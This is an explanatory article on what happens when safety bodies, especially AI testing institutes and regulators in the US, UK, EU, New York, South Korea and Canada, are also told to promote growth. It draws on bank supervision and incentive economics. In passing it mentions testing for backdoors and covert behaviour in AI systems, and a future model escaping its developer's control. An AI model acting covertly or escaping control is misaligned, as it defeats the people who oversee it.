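# What happens when AI safety bodies are also told to promote growth

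## What does it mean to give a safety body a growth mandate?

Governments set up safety bodies to protect the public from the failures of an industry. Bank supervisors try to keep banks from collapsing with their customers' deposits, aviation authorities certify aircraft, nuclear regulators license reactors, and since 2023 several governments have opened institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments often also make these bodies responsible for helping the industry they oversee, or the whole economy, to grow. A growth mandate is any legal duty, political instruction or organisational position that gives a safety body this responsibility. A body with both a safety goal and a growth goal has a dual mandate.

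Financial regulators have worked under dual mandates for decades, but the arrangement is new for AI bodies. For example, the US government's testing centre for advanced AI, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for national security risks. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Much of the evidence on how officials behave under two goals comes from banking, where examiners score thousands of firms on a common scale and some of those firms later fail. Bank examinations also show what a safety body does day to day and where a growth goal could alter its work.

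### What a bank supervisor does

A safety body with full powers sets standards, inspects firms, judges what it finds and acts on that judgement. In this field, "supervision" means the continuing inspection and judgement of individual firms, as distinct from writing rules for all of them.

The most important standard here concerns capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. If a bank lends $1,000 million, with $920 million supplied by depositors and other creditors and $80 million by its owners, its capital equals 8 per cent of its loans. If borrowers fail to repay $50 million, the owners bear the whole loss and the deposits are safe. If borrowers fail to repay $100 million, the owners lose everything, and the last $20 million falls on the depositors or on whoever insures them. Regulators therefore set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with the assets weighted by risk.

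Capital is a form of funding that a bank can lend out, so picturing it as money "set aside" can mislead, as Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) point out in *Bank capital and liquidity*. To raise capital's share of its funding, a bank can keep profits that it would otherwise have paid out, or sell new shares, as the Bank of England explains in *What is capital?* It can also lend less. That option creates a lasting conflict between safety and growth in capital requirements, although a bank with more capital may also keep lending through a recession that would cripple a bank with less.

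The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and inspects the many state-chartered banks it supervises. Under its *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), examiners visit each of these state-chartered banks at least once every twelve months, or every eighteen if the bank is small, well capitalised and well rated. They must have access to all the bank's records and employees. They review its loans, its controls and how its directors oversee the business.

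They then use their findings to give the bank a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals and other payments when due) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. They may weight some components more than others, depending on the bank, instead of taking an average, and they give management special consideration. A bank with more capital than the legal minimum can still get a 3 for capital if examiners think it has too little for the risks it runs. In the FDIC's definitions, failure "appears unlikely" for a bank with a composite of 3, is a distinct possibility at 4 if the problems aren't corrected, and is highly probable at 5.

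These definitions are about to change. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which US bank supervisors coordinate their examinations, finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components but ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt it. Until then, examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will use the existing version, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

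When a bank newly receives a composite score of 3 or worse, the FDIC gives its chief executive a letter. The bank must stabilise its risks and strengthen its finances, and it needs the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change its balance sheet. A score of 4 usually requires formal enforcement. Under the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), supervisors should have powers up to revoking a bank's licence. The principles are the minimum standard published by the international committee of bank supervisors, and most countries have endorsed them.

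Supervisors do not always use these powers. Forbearance means knowingly delaying action against a firm that breaks a standard or is failing. It has a bad reputation but is sometimes justified. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* links it to costlier financial crises, but adds that closing weak banks too readily could cause a collapse that patience would have avoided. Supervisory leniency is broader. It means treating a firm more gently than another supervisor would on the same facts, or than the same supervisor would under other incentives. An examiner is lenient, for example, if they give a firm a 2 where a colleague would have given it the worse rating of 3. The file then contains nothing to act on, so the question of forbearance never arises. This makes lenient judgments much harder to see from outside than a deadline that a supervisor lets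 slip.

### Regulators and evaluators

The FDIC is a regulator, a body with legal power to require, forbid or punish. Most of the new AI institutes are evaluators, which test models and report on them but cannot order or forbid anything. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, stated that it "is not a regulator", did not aim to designate any system as safe, and was not responsible for developers' decisions to release models. CAISI, the American centre, works through voluntary agreements with companies.

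An evaluator therefore inspects and judges, may help to write voluntary standards, and leaves the action to others. It cannot forbear, because it has no enforcement to delay. It can still be lenient in choosing which models and dangers to test, in wording a finding, or in deciding to publish late or not at all. An evaluator working by agreement is also in a weaker position than the FDIC's examiners, who have a statutory right to a bank's records, because it depends on the company for continued access. It would have some incentive to stay on good terms with the company even without a growth mandate, and anyone measuring a mandate's effect on an evaluator has to allow for that.

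### Five ways a growth goal reaches a safety body

Legislators can write growth into the statute as an objective equal to safety and leave the body to weigh the two. The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic case. From 1954 until Congress broke it up in 1974, it had to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and regulate that industry's safety.

Lawmakers can instead make growth a secondary objective, which the body must pursue only so far as its primary objective allows. The British Parliament did this in 2023 for the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

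A have-regard duty is lighter because officials must consider growth when they make decisions but do not have to achieve it. Many British regulators outside finance have this kind of duty to consider the desirability of economic growth.

A safety body can also take on a growth goal from the department or agency it belongs to. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and describes its mission as "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". An evaluator inside such an agency reports to people whose success depends on the industry's, even if its own tasks don't include promoting growth. Governments can move a body to another department without legislation. The UK's AI Security Institute began in the science and technology ministry and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

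The remaining route is informal pressure through appointments, budgets and ministers' letters. In 2026 the American centre renegotiated its testing agreements with AI companies, partly to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce. NIST announced that change publicly, but much pressure of this sort is not disclosed. The Basel Committee's safeguards against it indicate how it can be applied. Under them, the head of a supervisory authority should serve a minimum term and be removed only for reasons that are set out in law and made public, and the budget should not undermine the supervisor's autonomy. The FDIC tells staff to avoid any political communication with banks that could suggest politics influences an examination.

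These routes all differ from regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. An elected government may impose a growth mandate openly because it believes the public will benefit.

The Basel Committee, which sets the international benchmark for bank supervision, makes safety and soundness the primary objective. Any broader responsibility must be subordinate to that objective and not conflict with it, so growth can be a secondary objective but not an equal one. In practice, many supervisors fall short of this benchmark. *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act* (Adrian, Melo and colleagues, 2023), written for the International Monetary Fund, reported that more than half of jurisdictions lacked independent bank supervisors with a clear safety mandate, sound internal governance or adequate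 resources.

### What an official can defend on a hard case

The form of a growth mandate matters when the evidence supports two answers. It hardly matters in easy cases, because no growth duty would lead an examiner to pass a bank with no capital left.

Suppose the bank with $80 million of capital is a little above its legal minimum. It has lent heavily to developers of office buildings, and its managers don't keep good track of how much it might lose on those loans. It is also the main lender to small firms in its region. One experienced examiner would give it a composite rating of 2, and another would give it a 3. If it gets a 3, it will receive the letter and have to put off its plans to expand.

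If the supervisor has only a safety goal, an official who chooses the 2 must give reasons about the bank's condition, such as the quality of the loans or the managers' record in earlier downturns. "The region needs the credit" is not an answer to the question the official has to settle. (Even here the line is a little blurred. Among the factors that FDIC examiners weigh in scoring management is a "demonstrated willingness to serve the legitimate banking needs of the community".)

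Under a have-regard duty, the official can choose either score, as long as the file shows that someone considered growth. The duty makes the region's need for credit a legitimate factor but doesn't specify how much weight to give it, so a cautious official can note it and still give the 3.

Under a secondary growth objective, by contrast, the official should prefer a 2 if it would protect depositors as well as a 3, and should otherwise ignore growth. This rule firmly protects safety when the facts are clear. But the examiners disagree about whether the two scores would protect this bank's depositors equally well, so an official who leans towards growth can resolve the doubt in the bank's favour and still honestly write that safety came first.

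When growth is an equal objective, the official no longer has to claim that nothing was lost. He or she can concede that a rating of 2 carries more risk and argue that the lending is worth it. An official who gives a 3 now also has to explain, if asked, what happened to the growth goal.

When the growth goal comes from the body's place in a ministry, or from a minister's displeasure, officials give the same formal reasons for a decision as they would under a pure safety goal. The pressure instead affects who reviews the decision, who gets promoted and which unit loses staff next year. This leaves little for a court, a legislature or a later investigator to examine. So the legal ranking of the five forms, from an equal objective down to an informal request, need not match their effect. A minister who can dismiss the head of the agency may have much more influence than a duty to have regard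 to growth, which may change nothing if officials meet it with a standard paragraph.

### Too lenient, less timid, or the same as before

A growth mandate could make a safety body too lenient. It could also correct excessive caution, if officials have been stricter than safety requires because they are blamed for failures but not for loans or products that never appear. Or it could change nothing, because officials already considered growth or because other pressures on them are stronger.

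The argument over CAMELS bank ratings shows how the same supervision can look like vigilance or overreach. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, calls the management score uniquely subjective. The group complains that financially strong banks can get an unsatisfactory management score for not obeying examiners, and then face higher insurance premiums or a ban on mergers. *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026) argues in response that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of trouble ahead. The bankers' group has an obvious interest in the outcome, but that does not make it wrong. Both sides expect the scores to become gentler, so nobody can settle the matter by looking at the scores alone.

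How banks later perform could show whether a growth mandate has made examiners too lenient. Suppose examiners start giving a 2 to the sort of bank that used to get a 3, a worse rating. If those banks fail, or cost the insurance fund money, much more often than ordinary 2-rated banks, the new scores are too lenient. If they do no worse, and their customers get loans they would otherwise have been refused, the old scores were too harsh. However, a low failure rate among banks that used to get a 3 doesn't prove they were safe all along, because a 3 brings supervisory attention that may itself rescue a bank. Failures also come late and in clusters, so several good years can make even very lenient scoring look harmless.

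Evidence that a mandate changed nothing would be that a supervisor gives the same scores and acts as quickly, on the same facts, as it did before the mandate, or as a comparable body without one does. A comparison around the date of the law can miss a real effect if ministers were already pressing for growth, because officials may have become more lenient before the law passed. It can also overstate the effect, because a mandate often arrives with a new government and new agency heads, who might have eased supervision without it. The best studies therefore compare how two supervisors with different incentives treat the same bank.

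Evaluators produce less that can be counted, because they issue no common score and the harms they look for may be rare or may not yet have happened. The closest substitutes are whether they change which models and risks they test after receiving a growth mandate, how long they take to publish findings, and whether another evaluator with the same access to the same model reports more serious problems.

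## Which AI oversight bodies already have to promote the industry?

Most of the public bodies that test or oversee advanced AI already have some responsibility for the industry's success. In the EU and South Korea, their formal mandates include promoting the industry. In the UK, the responsibility comes mainly from the government departments around the testing body. In the US, it comes from both the formal mandate and the surrounding departments, and the civilian testing centre has less influence than the White House over how a new model reaches the market.

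### The American testing centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks, but safety was never its only purpose. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to test models for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented this work partly as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the institute would help harness AI for both the American people and "American business".

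Her successor, Howard Lutnick, gave promotion much more weight. In May 2025 he told an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June he turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the new centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

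The centre still works from the task list in that announcement. Its security tasks include leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in rival countries' systems, and developing testing methods with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. To serve the industry, it helps companies develop voluntary standards, works to secure American "dominance" of international standards, and resists foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It also compares American and rival systems and assesses how far foreign ones have spread, which could serve either purpose. Its general role is to be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research, so AI companies seek help from the same office that looks for dangers in their models.

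The list doesn't rank the centre's tasks. If the centre found a serious weakness in an American model, and a foreign regulator could use that finding to justify restrictions, one task would give staff a reason to report it fully and another a reason to report it quietly. Of the five forms of growth mandate, this is closest to an equal objective. But the centre's tasks come from the commerce secretary, not from Congress as the Atomic Energy Commission's did, so a later secretary could rewrite them as quickly as Lutnick did.

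The list also narrows the safety work to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other dangers, but an official could cite "demonstrable" as a reason to avoid speculative ones, such as a future model escaping its developer's control.

Some safety advocates were fairly relaxed about the change. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. He said lawmakers needed to give the centre enough resources and authority. The centre's later output partly supports his view. According to NIST, it has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, worked jointly with Britain's AI Security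 Institute, and drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The taskforce from 2024 had also grown to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

The 2026 name change had a different cause. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order requiring all departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) used the new name. Other agencies have been slower, and some still used "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*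 (2026). The order explains the "SI" but not why the new name puts innovation ahead of standards. That may mean little, because the center's current list of tasks matches Lutnick's original almost word for word, apart from the new term.

CAISSI's dependence on voluntary agreements may help explain what it publishes. The models that NIST names in its recent announcements of CAISSI evaluations are Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Both companies release their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so CAISSI can test the models without asking permission. Most leading American models are closed, and testing them before release requires the developer's cooperation.

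Some projects involve both sides of the mandate. In October 2026 Scale, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published a safety benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop reported that the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. Scale is also part of the industry that CAISSI has to assist.

### Who decides when an American model comes out?

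The developer legally decides, but in practice the White House has had a growing say since the summer of 2026, and it does not act through CAISI.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave security agencies the main oversight role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design the arrangement in consultation with NIST, but the order gives CAISI no separate role.

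The order also gives everyone who carries it out a dual mandate. Its stated policy is to promote "AI innovation and security", and its opening paragraph rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the review section may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People who attended White House briefings described it to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would have to hold the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs.

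The government had by then begun to influence releases directly. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a company may be legally free to release a model and still think it unwise to refuse the president's staff. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

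In the autumn the president added a task force. He first described the idea on social media in September, promising that as AI grew the government would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it" while also "looking for BAD" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*). A week later the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on 4 October. Its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

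The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, lead the task force. Its members also include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. At its first official meeting on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

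The force's announced job is to advise, and it does not approve releases, but it has begun to make demands of companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so the deadline relies mostly on the same informal influence as the July requests. The president told the force to promote growth, and he has not said whether growth or safety comes first when they conflict.

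### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would replace much of this informal influence with legal powers, but none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues write that the proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced AI, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would stay in force.

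The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

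The bills would create quite different powers, but they all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and that choice affects its independence most directly. Commerce exists largely to help American business, so a regulator there would have a growth mandate because of its position. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security is already in this situation. It licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips, while other Commerce staff help American companies sell abroad.

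The importance of the regulator's location would depend largely on whether the secretary could overturn its refusals. The stakes would be highest under the MONITOR Act, because the regulator would have to approve or refuse every advanced model, and a refusal would immediately and visibly harm a particular company.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is not itself tasked with promoting growth. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models, often before release, and funds research on making them safer. Developers give it access voluntarily. A House of Commons committee has called for a separate AI regulator, but Parliament has not created one.

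The government has nonetheless tied the institute closely to growth. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and presented the change as a step towards growing the economy with AI. His department's headline was "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change" (the Plan for Change is the government's programme). Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

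In July 2026 the institute moved to the Cabinet Office from the department that sponsors the British technology industry. The Cabinet Office doesn't speak for a particular industry, but the institute now sits alongside the officials responsible for AI strategy and for getting AI into wider use. The government has also given its AI Taskforce a growth brief. The institute's growth mandate therefore comes from its place in government, and it could change with the next reorganisation of Whitehall.

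Ministers have made more explicit demands of the regulators that oversee AI in particular sectors, such as medicines, finance and communications. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government and ministers published in January 2025, recommended that departments include "enabling safe AI innovation" in the strategic guidance they give regulators. It also recommended that regulators run sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules and close supervision. Regulators would report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI, using measures such as how long they took to publish guidance and make licensing decisions.

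Many of these regulators already had a duty to have regard to growth. The annual report goes further because officials must find examples each year of growth they have enabled. The government accepted the recommendation. Clifford also suggested that, if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, ministers could consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to issue trial licences that override sector rules.

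### The European Union, New York, South Korea and Canada

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 within its digital policy department. The office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the bodies now in operation.

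The EU AI Office's founding decision also requires it to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. When the office launched, the Commission assigned regulation, safety and innovation policy to different units, but a single director is responsible for all of them. Growth is in effect an equal objective to safety, although the AI Act's legal duties on developers limit how far officials can sacrifice safety for growth.

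New York's RAISE Act covers the safety of the most advanced AI models. The state has placed the office that will administer it in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From 1 January 2027, AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

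The department's 2011 founding law requires its head, the superintendent, to foster the growth of New York's financial industry through "judicious regulation and vigilant supervision" and to keep financial firms sound. That duty covers banks and insurers, so the AI office has no duty to help AI developers prosper. The duty might still affect the office indirectly if financial firms came to depend on those developers' models and objected to restrictions on them. Among the bodies described here, New York's has the weakest mandate to promote AI.

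South Korea gave one ministry both goals. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT writes a national AI plan every three years and supports research, training data, data centres and small AI companies. It also enforces the Act's safety and transparency rules, which include labels on AI-generated content, risk management for the most computationally demanding models, and extra duties for AI in sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). It also announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, which it said would give companies time to adapt.

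Canada nearly adopted a similar arrangement. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a bill the government introduced in June 2022, would have made the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry responsible for enforcing rules on high-impact AI systems. The minister could have appointed a senior official of the same ministry as AI and Data Commissioner to help. Critics, including Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the commissioner would not be independent. The commissioner would have worked for, and received powers from, the minister whose job was to build up the Canadian AI industry. A commissioner who wanted to penalise a company might have needed the support of a minister who had just announced a subsidy for it. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session. Legislators had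 not resolved the objection, and there is no record of how such a commissioner would have behaved.

| Body | Main written tasks | Where it sits | Powers | Growth mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Test models for security risks, assist industry, resist foreign regulation | NIST, Commerce Department | None; voluntary agreements | Equal objective, by the secretary's instruction; also position |
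| SI Force (US) | Report on AI's risks, opportunities and the federal role | White House | Advice and informal demands | President's instruction, with no ranking of goals |
| Proposed regulator (US, three bills) | Evaluate advanced models | Commerce Department | Could block dangerous models | Position, at least |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test models, research risks | Cabinet Office | None; voluntary access | Position |
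| Sector regulators (UK) | Oversee AI within their own sectors | Various | Statutory, by sector | Have-regard duty for many; annual reports on AI growth |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforce general-purpose model rules, promote uptake | European Commission's digital department | Orders, withdrawal, fines through the Commission | Equal objective |
| RAISE Act office (New York) | Oversee large developers' safety disclosures | Department of Financial Services | Disclosure rules; state can seek penalties | None for AI; the department has one for finance |
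| Ministry of Science and ICT (South Korea) | Develop the AI industry, enforce safety rules | Is itself the ministry | Investigations, orders, small fines | Equal objective |
| AI and Data Commissioner (Canada, lapsed) | Help the minister enforce AIDA | Industry ministry | Only those the minister delegated | Position |

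## Why would a second goal weaken the first?

A growth mandate can weaken a body's safety work even if no company lobbies its officials and all of them care about safety. People with two tasks tend to put more effort into the one that earns them more credit, and results on growth usually earn credit sooner. Economists first worked out this argument for ordinary employment. But under other assumptions, the same reasoning implies that officials who answer only for safety are too cautious and that a growth goal would correct this.

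### How rewards divide an official's effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when an employer wants several things from one worker and can measure some of them better than others. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardized tests measure poorly. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can serve the employer better than a bonus even when the tests measure basic skills accurately.

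They applied the same reasoning to a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful the work is. Suppose the job is worthless without care, and the builder can freely shift attention between punctuality and care. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to stop taking care, so the homeowner should pay a flat price.

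Public officials seldom get bonuses, but politicians can reward and punish them in other ways. In *Too Many Things to Do*, a study of American agencies with several goals, Biber (2009) notes that Congress can cut an agency's budget or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and that a president can remove political appointees. These tools are less precise than a bonus and take politicians more time. Officials also care about promotion and their next job.

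A simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how such rewards work. An official chooses an amount of safety effort, s, and growth effort, g, to make this sum as large as possible:

a·s + b·g − (s² + g² + 2k·s·g)/2

Here a is the reward for each unit of safety effort and b the reward for each unit of growth effort. The part after the minus sign is the burden of the work on the official, which grows faster the more the official is already doing. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, the tasks compete because work on one makes the other harder, while a negative k means that work on one makes the other easier.

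The official adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. This gives two equations, a = s + k·g and b = g + k·s, and solving them gives the safety effort:

s = (a − k·b)/(1 − k²)

Swapping a and b in the formula gives the growth effort. The formula holds only if both efforts are positive. If it gives a negative number for growth, the official does no growth work, and safety effort equals a.

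| How the tasks interact | Reward for safety (a) | Reward for growth (b) | Safety effort (s) | Growth effort (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They compete | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| They help each other | 1 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 1.73 |

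Suppose the same few specialists test AI models for dangerous abilities and help companies write standards. In this example, their safety effort is 1 when they get full credit for safety and none for growth. When the reward for growth rises to 0.8, their safety effort falls to 0.8, even though nobody has reduced the credit for testing or told them to care less about it. Their effort falls because the work on standards makes each further hour of testing more of a strain.

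With these numbers, a growth goal with a reward below 0.5 would have changed nothing, because the team would have lost more on safety than it gained by working on growth. A regulator may be in this position if it can meet a duty to have regard to growth with a standard paragraph.

Now suppose managers notice only half of what the team achieves on safety, so a is 0.5. The team's safety effort is then 0.5 without a growth goal and 0.13 with a growth reward of 0.8. That is a loss of almost three-quarters, compared with a fifth when managers could see the results properly. A growth goal therefore does the most damage in bodies where safety work already earns little credit.

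If the tasks help each other, the growth reward raises safety effort from 1.33 to 1.87. A possible example is the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs for new financial products, which *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites as good regulation. Staff who want more products to reach the market can also see the products' faults earlier there. When tasks help each other, a growth reward can even make up for poor information about safety. With a at 0.5, it raises safety effort from 0.67 to 1.2.

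Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. In the competing case, a minister who wants to keep the growth reward at 0.8 must raise the safety reward from 1 to 1.15 to restore the original safety effort. If the safety reward started at 0.5, the minister must raise it to about 0.78, which is hard to do if it was low because nobody could see the results. If nobody can measure safety work, the minister can encourage it only by cutting the reward for growth.

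An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. That works when the tasks are separate jobs, as testing models and writing standards might be, but not for the bank examiner hesitating between a rating of 2 and a 3, because that decision affects both the depositors' safety and the region's supply of credit.

The model exaggerates how calculating officials are. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some amount of work, and that up to that amount a worker on a fixed salary will divide their effort however the employer asks. Most civil servants are on fixed salaries. If ministers asked them to spend a little time on growth and attached no reward, they might do so and otherwise carry on as before. Problems would start once ministers measured the work on growth. Under Britain's AI plan, for example, yearly growth reports would give officials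 credit for speed, but there would be no matching count of the harms that regulators prevented.

### Why safety earns less credit

A company waiting for approval of a product knows how long it has waited and can complain to a minister about lost sales. If inspectors prevent a disaster, there are no victims to complain, and often even the inspectors never learn that it was coming.

Accident records do little to fill this gap when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful official keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1 per cent a year, and a careless one lets it reach 2 per cent. After four years, the careful official has a 96 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 92 per cent chance. If both records are clean, a minister learns almost nothing from them about who did the better job. The minister can, however, check licensing times every month.

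Biber argues that agencies will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Regulatory capture could make the neglect worse, but the argument applies even if officials want exactly what legislators want, because legislators can't be sure of officials' motives and so judge them by results. Officials then have a reason to produce the results that legislators can see.

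Better measures could in principle solve this problem, but Biber's main case, the US Forest Service, suggests that agencies are often slow to look for them. Congress originally told the service to protect water supplies and produce timber, then in 1960 and 1976 required it to look after wildlife, recreation and scenery as well. Timber is easy to measure, but rare animals are hard to find and people disagree about what makes a landscape beautiful. The service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. When wildlife biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, the service was slow to gather information about the owl.

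The Forest Service is an imperfect test of Biber's argument, because congressional committees and President Reagan were pressing it to cut more timber during the same years. The service might have neglected the owl even if owls had been easy to count. Still, its delay in gathering information fits the argument well, since an agency doesn't have to defend losses it hasn't measured.

Biber also cites an example from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The FBI long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, at the expense of investigating drug dealing and other organized crime, because they were easier to investigate and prosecute and carried less risk of corruption and scandal. All of these were crime-fighting tasks, so an agency can neglect its harder work even without a second goal such as growth.

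### What a single mission is worth

A second goal may also reduce the total effort that officials make. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, modelled officials who work hard mainly to build a reputation that will help their careers. They found that incentives weaken when an agency pursues several missions, and weaken further when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing. If a single-purpose bank supervisor lets several banks fail, future employers can draw conclusions about the people in charge. If the supervisor was also supposed to increase lending, the same failures might reflect poor judgement or a deliberate choice to favour credit. Employers then learn less about officials' ability from good or bad results, so officials gain less from working hard.

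In the same model, agencies with several missions get less autonomy, and officials who specialise have stronger incentives. Autonomy matters especially for safety bodies, because ministers can more easily put pressure on a less autonomous supervisor over an individual case.

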